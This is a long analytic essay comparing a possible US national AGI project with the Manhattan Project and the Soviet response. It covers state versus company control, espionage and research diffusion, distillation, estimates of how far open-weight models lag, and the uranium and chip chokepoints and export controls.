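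Tooze overstates the role of private companies in AI's origins. Machine learning developed largely in publicly funded universities, and companies came to dominate later. They released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022. Commerce also played a part in the nuclear race. Tooze himself cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of this went to contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would continue. In AI the profit motive came first, but in the nuclear race it followed the state's decision to build the bomb.

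Tooze's point about stopping is the one most relevant to whether a national AGI project would provoke China. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash, but halting the AI boom very well might. If so, the American effort would be costly for Washington to slow, and China would still have a great deal to react to even if Washington rejected a national project.

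Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is more concerned with who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. She compares this with the power of Altman or Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm would come indirectly, through people who misused the model, but she thinks both cases place too much responsibility on one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

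The comparison is useful, though a president at least holds elected office, while a company head answers mainly to directors and investors. It also points to a difficulty for diplomacy. Stalin had to work out the intentions of one American decision-maker, whereas Chinese leaders have to guess at those of several company heads as well as the president, who may be unable to promise restraint on the companies' behalf.

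### Would a takeover provoke much?

People draw opposite conclusions from this about how China would respond to a national AGI project in the US. Some think a government takeover would give Beijing little new to respond to, because American companies already race each other and Chinese companies for profit, and Beijing can watch them do it. Others think the takeover itself would alarm Beijing. A government that takes over the best models is presumably seeking power rather than customers, and a rival's defence ministry would have to plan on that basis. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, gives this second view some support when it calls it "tempting, although misleading" to project the battle between companies onto states. On that reading, people are wrong to see a contest between states now, but a takeover might create one.

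Richardson's equation separates the two claims. In the earlier table, doubling American effort raised the effort of the rival driven mostly by its own motives only from 10 to 12. If American effort stays at 10 but nationalisation raises that rival's k from 0.2 to 0.8, the rival's effort rises to 16. So changing ownership could matter more than doubling effort, if the rival thinks ownership is important. It would matter less if Washington already controlled the companies or Beijing assumed that it did.

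### How much Washington controlled in 2026

The Trump administration's stated policy in 2026 was to cooperate with AI companies. In May the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers that gave it access to new models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Later that month Trump cancelled the signing of a broader order because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. The order he signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register (2026), commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector". It gives the government early access, on a voluntary basis, to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and The Washington Times (2026) noted that it forbids interpreting this as a licensing requirement.

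Later measures also relied on companies' cooperation, whereas Stalin's 1945 edict was compulsory. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. On 29 September the administration announced an order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the preference for working with companies over regulating them.

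The government is also a fairly small customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). By Wu's figures, the technology companies spent more than 1,700 times as much on infrastructure.

The contract led to the sharpest conflict so far between the US government and an AI company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production, and reportedly suggested using it to obtain the technology on his own terms. In February 2026 he and Trump instead designated Anthropic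 a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, on a different legal basis, by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Groves had no such worry about DuPont, because the Army owned both Hanford and the plutonium.

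This was real coercion, but it left the Pentagon with less access to one of the leading models. That would be an odd result if the laboratories were already arms of the state, because a government running a national AGI project would be unlikely to begin by reducing its own access.

The US government might take partial ownership of AI companies. In June Trump said that it would be "a beautiful thing" to make a partnership out of the AI revolution. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, observed that this put him close to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting leading AI companies each give the government 5 per cent of their shares. In September Trump told Time that he would not nationalise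 the laboratories but might take stakes in them, as he had in the chipmaker Intel, where the government holds 10 per cent. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in that company.

A 5 per cent government stake in an AI company would bring the Treasury some money without letting Washington set research goals. A financial crisis might involve the state much more deeply. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) cites one measure by which the AI bubble is seventeen times the size of the dot-com bubble, and suggests that Altman is already positioning OpenAI for a bailout. If Washington rescued a laboratory to protect the economy, Beijing would have to judge whether that was the real reason.

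### Company and country, seen from Beijing

Chinese authorities have not treated American companies as simply private. In 2021 the Chinese military kept Tesla cars out of its compounds, reportedly for fear of what their cameras might record. In 2023 Beijing barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips, seven months after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its chips had back doors. But Tesla kept making cars at its own Shanghai factory throughout. Beijing seems to decide product by product, doing business with American firms unless the product bears on security, as a frontier model almost certainly does.

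American officials have also blurred the line between state programmes and private companies. Gibbons notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, and the White House has compared its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project. Industry contributed to this rhetoric. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the influence of a government commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and "stacked with industry insiders". In 2021 the commission warned about China's plans and called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and closer ties with commercial AI providers.

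A Chinese analyst could read the Anthropic case either way. The company refused its own defence ministry and took it to court, which suggests independence, but the ministry could still punish the company and had threatened to go further. Military planners would care mainly about whether Washington could use the best models in a crisis, and a cautious planner would assume that it could.

So Beijing probably already reacts to American AI more strongly than it would to a purely commercial rival, and nationalisation would add less than the second camp expects. In the example above, raising k from 0.2 to 0.8 added 6 units, but if k is already 0.5, raising it to 0.8 adds only 3. A takeover would still add something, because it would remove the commercial explanation for American data centres that Chinese officials who do not want an expensive race can now offer their colleagues.

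The Soviet state owned everything it needed to respond to the American atomic programme, whereas companies build most of China's leading models. Some of their response to American progress is ordinary competition that needs no order from Beijing. Martin and Halina point to China's civil-military fusion, a policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, as a possible step towards the concentration of expertise seen in the 1940s. The Chinese state could probably reassign researchers with less resistance than the US government would meet, given that American courts have spent months considering whether the Pentagon may stop using one company's software.

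### Does the state have to take over at all?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that the American government will take charge of AGI development in "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*. He draws on the history of the atomic bomb. The government acted once most of the relevant scientists believed that a bomb was close, and he expects a similar consensus to form about superintelligence. A frightening demonstration, which might be a model helping novices make biological weapons or hacking critical systems by itself, would then persuade officials that the technology is militarily decisive. He expects the core research team of a few hundred people to move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028.

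*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about the speed and military importance of AI but rejects his conclusion. Electricity also spread fast, and every tank and missile depends on it, yet its development never led to a Manhattan Project. The same is true of steel, computing and jet engines. Knowing how to generate electricity is not enough to build a B-2 bomber, so a government can leave the early stages of production open and guard only the last few. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees nearly the whole supply chain.

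The argument depends on whether a trained model is more like electricity or more like a bomb. The essay, published in 2024, cited a test of real software tasks in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, solved about 2 per cent of the problems by itself and 14 to 23 per cent with extra software built around it. On that evidence, military value would lie largely in the extra software, which armed forces know how to keep secret. The models of 2026 do far more with general-purpose tools, so the extra software matters less and a stolen model is worth more.

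In reply to the essay, one reader argued that if the hard step is training the model on a cluster costing around $100 billion, an adversary who steals the trained model skips that step, so the government has to get involved to prevent the theft. This is a persuasive case for government involvement in security, but not for government ownership. Private companies have built American bombers for decades under strict secrecy rules, and the government could impose similar rules on AI laboratories without owning them.

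Martin and Halina compare AI to the electrical grid, which began in private hands and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Adam Thierer opposes state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major revolution in communications eventually leads to calls for it. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take over because he thinks the technology is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs. His reasons have little to do with beating China, but Chinese leaders might not believe that. Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima is a warning that a rival can think an action is aimed at it when the target is elsewhere.

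Some proposals fall between these positions and would have the government coordinate and pay. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes mobilising public and private talent around AI infrastructure, with the kind of multiyear contracts that the congressional commission recommended in 2024. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* takes its name from the 2020 programme in which Washington paid companies in advance for vaccines. The article points out that although private firms did much of the work on the bomb and the Moon landings, the government planned and scheduled both.

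Hiring AI companies under contract would do little to distinguish an AGI effort from a state weapons programme, since DuPont ran Hanford under contract too. Hanford belonged to a weapons programme because the Army decided what it would make and took everything it made. If Washington paid AI companies to build AGI and let them go on selling the same models to the public, Beijing could still see an industry with a large government customer. If Washington reserved the best models for itself, Beijing would have good reason to see a second Manhattan Project, even if the companies stayed privately owned.

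## Atomic espionage and the open spread of AI research

Soviet physicists began with much the same knowledge as the Americans, because the discoveries that made a bomb conceivable had appeared in ordinary scientific journals. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938 and published almost immediately. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade colleagues to keep the next step secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and by late April 1939 had shown in *Nature* that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord judges that nobody could have contained the news after that.

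Published research could still go unnoticed. In 1940 American physicists described in *Physical Review* how they had made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Soviet scientists found the article only three years later, after intelligence reports had alerted them to plutonium.

Soviet physicists had also made a mistake about reactors. A reactor needs a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium atoms. The physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and in 1940 they calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which nobody could yet produce in quantity. In 1943 they learned from spies that the British and Americans were working on reactors that used natural uranium. They needed only to know that this could be done. They then tried other layouts on paper and almost at once found the right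 one, with the uranium spaced through the moderator in a lattice.

### Fuchs, his fellow spies and the Smyth Report

The British report that reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941 came from John Cairncross, private secretary to a minister with access to secret files. Klaus Fuchs had joined the British atomic programme that May and moved to Los Alamos in August 1944. Fortune (2023) also lists as spies Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, David Greenglass, a machinist there, and the British scientist Alan Nunn May. Groves later blamed the British for failing to identify Fuchs, but MI5, Britain's security service, knew only that he was anti-Nazi and had no reliable evidence that he was a communist. Soviet recruiters seldom offered such men money and, according to Ord, did better by appealing to the "good of the world".

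Kurchatov noted in 1944 that the latest batch of material from the spies ran to about 3,000 pages, and another Soviet source later put the total at 10,000. The most valuable material concerned implosion, which uses shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. In October 1945, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Beria received a detailed plan of the American implosion bomb for his scientists to copy.

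By then the American government had published a good deal itself. Groves knew his scientists would scatter after the war and some would talk, so he commissioned a public account that would let the government prosecute anyone who disclosed more than it did. That account, the Smyth Report, came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. Soviet scientists already knew most of what was in it and used it mainly to check their spies' reports, which was useful because Beria had little trust in those reports.

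The Soviets also got one secret from the Smyth Report by accident. The first release contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence before the second release, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the gap and realised that the problem was important.

Ord reports that historians often credit espionage with saving the Soviet Union one to two years. Richard Rhodes, a historian of the atomic and hydrogen bombs, estimates two years, mainly because Soviet scientists learned of plutonium in March 1943 instead of August 1945. The higher figure is open to question because Kurchatov's laboratory was still tiny at the start of 1944 and could do little on an industrial scale with what it had learned. The implosion plans, however, arrived in October 1945, just as the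 Soviet state was ready to fund their use.

### The long road from the plans to RDS-1

Soviet leaders decided that their first bomb, RDS-1, would follow the American plutonium design, which spared Kurchatov's team the risk of testing an unproven one. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes RDS-1 as a near copy of Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb. RDS-1 yielded about 22 kilotons and Fat Man about 21.

Even with the plans, the Soviets still had nearly all the work to do. The Soviet Council of Ministers' *Resolution, No. 1286-525, On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946), which Stalin signed that June, gave a new design bureau until 1 January 1948 to have RDS-1 ready for testing. The bureau's first four laboratories were not due to start work until the autumn of 1946. The interior ministry could take up to 100 square kilometres of a nature reserve for the site and build there without approved plans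 or cost estimates. An institute of the Ministry of Agricultural Machine Building had to use small-scale models to find out how strongly and how fast the explosives would compress the bomb's core (called a "fuel mixture" because the resolution refers to the bomb as a jet engine). The foreign trade ministry had to look for a single precision drilling machine. The Soviet Union tested RDS-1 about twenty months after the January 1948 deadline.

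The Manhattan Project's costs suggest why stolen documents saved the Soviet Union so little time. All the scientific work, theoretical and experimental, came to only 8 per cent of the total, while the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford took 80 per cent. Spies could save the Soviet Union part of the 8 per cent, along with some expensive false starts, but it still had to find the uranium, build the plants and train people to run them. Similarly, Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos with American permission.

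The delays shortened once a country had an atomic industry. The United States tested a fusion bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1953, or in 1955 counting only bombs that got most of their energy from fusion. China tested a fusion bomb in 1967, only three years after its first fission bomb. China's AI companies already have laboratories, data centres and experienced staff, so in this respect they are more like the Soviet Union in 1952 than in 1945.

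### Papers, people and downloads

Governments kept the scientists of both bomb programmes isolated. By contrast, much recent progress in AI comes from companies releasing their models openly, as the Modern War Institute article points out. A new training technique is also much easier to adopt than a new way of separating isotopes, because a laboratory that reads about the technique can try it on the computers it already has.

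*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examines whether such channels let laboratories keep up with rivals that have ten times as much computing power. Many Chinese companies are at this disadvantage. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing power than the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Other groups copy AI advances quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories followed within months, some with much less training compute. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first runner showed it was possible.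 The Soviet reactor calculations of 1943 followed the same pattern.

But Epoch AI doubts that copying closes a tenfold gap. Even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would keep working during that time. Leading laboratories also read their followers' papers, including DeepSeek's papers on using less compute.

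When AI researchers change employers, they take with them the kind of knowledge that Fuchs had to smuggle out on paper. They move in both directions between the United States and China, though the United States probably gains more at present. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. A national AGI project that admitted only American citizens would probably lead some of these Chinese researchers to return home.

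Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, transfer the most at once because the user receives a finished product. The best of them are now Chinese, so Chinese companies give away more than they receive through this channel. Being behind may make it easier to share. Ord suggests that the Soviet programme was less secretive than the American one because a follower has less to lose from spies. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his way to Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow, local children directed him to the place "where they're making the atomic bomb". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that by September American officials had debated closing this channel with a ban and decided against it.

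### How much does distillation explain?

A company with an account can send millions of questions to a commercial AI model and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation when the commercial model is the stronger of the two. Soviet physicists had no equivalent way to learn from American bombs.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic had made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier that year. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, according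 to Reuters (2026) in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Both sides have an interest in their answer, so independent estimates are useful. Distillation works. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, scored 72.6 per cent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1 itself. Distillation also needs fairly little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But smaller models benefit less, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 per cent.

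Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a laboratory's compute go several times further, but not far enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. If it made compute go four times as far, a company with a tenth of its rival's compute would still have the equivalent of only two-fifths. Distillation also cannot replace the training stage in which a model learns to reason by trial and error, which requires a lot of engineering. The newsletter Interconnects describes Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in the summer of 2026, as the work of a laboratory that had done well in every area, from data and algorithms to the environments in which models practise. This evidence favours the developers' account over Washington's, though none of it measures what the six companies did.

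How much Chinese progress depends on distillation affects the argument from provocation. If distillation is the main source, Washington could halt much of that progress by withdrawing the best American models from sale, which would give Beijing a strong reason to pay for a substitute. If it is one factor among several, Chinese companies would lose some ground but continue to progress.

### How far behind the followers are

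*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a proprietary model on public sale first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Each gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model replaces the one being measured. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November.

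The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) compares Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with earlier proprietary models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tracks the gap with its own tests. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that AISI's July estimate has broadly held, after the gap fell from a range of six to ten months during most of 2025.

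Other estimates cover general ability. Epoch AI's own measurements, collected in *Open-weight models*, put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla bases its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. Proprietary models can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, and the length they can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on benchmarks with public questions to results on those with secret questions.

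| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack tasks | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Secret benchmarks | 8–10 |

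The last two rows give reason to treat the shorter figures with caution. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are especially prone to this. The followers may be further behind than Raschka's three months on tasks nobody has prepared for.

The public gap also leaves out how long each side keeps its models to itself. The real lead is

real lead = public gap + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

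If the public gap is three months, and the leading American company holds its model back for four months while the Chinese company holds its own back for one, the real lead is six months. Raschka likewise warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The real lead can also be smaller than the public gap, because a Chinese company may have a better model than the one it gives away.

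### What a secret project would close off

These figures seem to undermine the comparison with 1945. Stalin had no bomb during the four-year American monopoly, whereas a Chinese ministry can download a model that matches the best one on sale in the United States at the beginning of September. If China will always be just a few months behind, it has no long monopoly to break and much less need for a crash programme.

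But the measurements come from a period in which American companies publish papers, sell access to most of their best models and lose staff to competitors. A secret national AGI project would stop publishing papers, take its best models off the market and restrict where its researchers could work next. It would therefore remove much of the diffusion that makes a Soviet-style response less likely today.

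Anthropic ran a partial test of this in 2026. In the spring it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and released it only to selected users. In May Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone could download a model with similarly strong abilities about five months after the announcement. So restricting access did not hold rivals back for long. But the restriction was mild. Anthropic had announced what the model could do, so every competitor knew the goal was reachable, and Anthropic's employees were free to leave.

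Ord concludes from the record of Soviet spying that even an AI group that tightened its security to match that of Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to leak within roughly two months to two years of a breakthrough. He therefore argues against postponing safety work until just before AGI, since rivals would be too close behind to leave time for it. He grants some force to the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, with the help of communist sympathisers whom no modern state could match. But he suspects that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers in much the same way.

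Ord's range is wide, and it applies to ideas, not trained models. Soviet scientists had the implosion plans for nearly four years before they tested a bomb. AI companies can act on an idea much faster, but they still need to train a model. Epoch AI allows three months for this, which brings the total lag to between five months and a little over two years, provided the rival has enough chips. Ord's conclusion that secrecy would gain little time is therefore persuasive when that lag is compared with the four-year monopoly. But today's gap is only three to seven months, so Los Alamos-style secrecy might achieve nothing or might multiply the American lead several times over. In an intelligence explosion, even a lead at the low end of that range could frighten a rival.

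Secrecy would also make theft more attractive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copied it would have the finished product, whereas Soviet engineers had to build factories from Fuchs's descriptions. At present, a thief who stole a model already on sale would get something only a few months ahead of what he could download for free. An unreleased model from a national project could be worth far more, especially if it were good enough at AI research to help build its successor. Otherwise, the thief would have a model that soon became outdated and would not know how to make the next one.

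A government also could not close these channels unnoticed. Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when prominent physicists and chemists stopped appearing in the journals. If the best-known AI researchers stopped publishing and their employers stopped releasing new models, Beijing could infer without any spies that a secret AGI project was under way.

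## Uranium then, advanced chips now

Soviet physicists could not have built a bomb in 1945, however many American documents they had, because they had almost no uranium. Chinese companies that read every published paper still need advanced chips, and that need is the best reason to doubt that China could match an American AGI project as the Soviet Union matched the Manhattan Project. The United States and its allies hold a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others, though the Americans and British also believed in 1945 that they held one in uranium.

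### The Combined Development Trust

In June 1944 the American and British governments created the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy uranium and thorium ores. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes it as Groves's effort to control the world market. *Manhattan Project feed materials program* says the Trust paid from an account that escaped the usual auditing. The two governments wanted far more ore than the wartime bombs required. By January 1947 the Manhattan Project had acquired about 9,100 metric tons of material, 68 per cent of it from the Belgian Congo and most of the rest from Colorado and Canada.

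The purchases seemed to have worked. In a secret letter of December 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, Groves (1945) calculated that the Trust's group of countries controlled 97 per cent of the output of the countries then producing uranium. But he knew the control was incomplete, because Sweden held 40 per cent of the large, lower-grade deposits that could be developed soon, and Russia and Argentina together held 65 per cent of those that might become usable in ten years or more, regardless of cost. He judged Soviet ore far inferior and probably unusable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

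Stalin did disregard the costs, telling Kurchatov the following month to spare no expense. Groves had understood the geology fairly well, but he treated the price of using poor ore as a barrier when the Soviet leadership was willing to pay it.

### Barrels in a leather tannery

In *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, Oleynikov (2000) calls the Soviet Union "catastrophically short of uranium" at the end of the war. In 1943 it bought 10 kilograms of uranium metal and 300 kilograms of uranium compounds from the United States. Groves allowed the sale because a refusal would have hinted at the American programme, and because he hoped to follow the shipment to the Soviet laboratory. By May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide, while Groves thought an atomic energy project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons.

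Soviet search teams followed the Red Army into Germany and Austria. One found nearly 340 kilograms of uranium metal in Vienna, and another found about 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide at a bombed factory in Oranienburg, north of Berlin. Two physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned from company records that a German firm had shipped several hundred tons more. After a night with Soviet counterintelligence, one of the firm's managers admitted that the uranium was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and the physicists visited nine before finding over 100 tons in barrels at a leather tannery in the tenth, Neustadt am Glewe.

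The teams sent home about 300 tons of oxide and other compounds. Uranium oxide is roughly 85 per cent uranium by weight, so this contained about 250 tons of the metal. The first Soviet experimental reactor took 46 tons and the first plutonium production reactor took 150, so the German stock could have filled both. Kurchatov believed the stock had saved the project a year. By the time Groves wrote his letter, the Soviet Union had held three times his minimum stock for several months.

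A weapons programme also needs fresh ore every year. According to *Soviet atomic bomb project*, the Soviet Union got it mainly from Wismut, a mining company it ran in East Germany, and from Central Asian mines such as Taboshar in Tajikistan. It had some experience to draw on. Before the First World War, merchants shipped ore from the Central Asian mine of Tiuia-Muiun abroad for processing. Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters* explains that revolution and civil war cut off this trade, which left Soviet scientists with radioactive material to study.

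Because uranium was scarce, about half of the people in the Soviet programme in 1951 were mining it or looking for it. But if Kurchatov's estimate is right, the Soviet test would have slipped only from 1949 to about 1950 even if the Allies had removed every barrel of uranium from Germany. The Trust made the Soviet bomb more expensive and might have delayed it somewhat. It could not have stopped a government that was willing to spend whatever it took and whose army occupied land with uranium.

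### From a design to a data centre

The chokepoint in AI chips is manufacturing, which passes through several countries. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs chips and sends the designs to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints them onto silicon to make logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. The more transistors TSMC can fit into each square millimetre, the more work a die can do.

To print the densest circuits, a factory needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, for around $250 million each. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), lasers in these machines hit droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a 200,000-degree plasma, and mirrors focus the ultraviolet light it gives off. The German company Zeiss takes months to make each set of mirrors. ASML had a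 working prototype in 2001, but its machines didn't produce commercial chips until 2019.

The manufacturer then places logic dies in a package beside high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies that supply data quickly enough to keep the logic dies in use. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two logic dies to eight of these stacks. Finally, the owner of a data centre connects tens of thousands of finished chips to train one model.

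Washington can intervene at each of these stages and has done so. Without EUV machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, must use older lithography and expose each layer several times, which is slow and costly. Epoch AI finds that SMIC's best process packs transistors about half as densely as TSMC's. Memory is currently an even tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but that only 240,000 of them will have high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. These firms had collected more than 10 million stacks before Washington restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

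Electricity, by contrast, is plentiful in China. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest AI data centres. Yet *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that it has roughly 7 per cent of the compute of Colossus 2, an American data centre and the world's largest. The paper attributes the difference to chips.

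### Controls and the ways round them

The American government first restricted the machines used to make advanced chips. In 2018 it pressed the Netherlands to block sales of EUV machines to China, and ASML says no customer there has ever received one. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its two best chips and sold the modified versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers for a year. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s.

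The department closed that gap in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of the contemporary H200 but high memory bandwidth. This made it poor for training models and very good for running them. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted that chip too in April 2025. Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again that July, and H200 sales in December.

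By November 2026 the largest remaining gap in US export controls was chip rental. A Chinese company could not import the best Nvidia chips, but it could use them over the internet in a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, moved to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) presented the rule as aligning remote access with existing controls on chip shipments.

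The rule requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 16,000 units. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s, a small fraction of what training a frontier model requires. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, unless they belong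 to an American company.

### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk counted the compute available to Chinese companies by source. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, the arithmetic power of one H100.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
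| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

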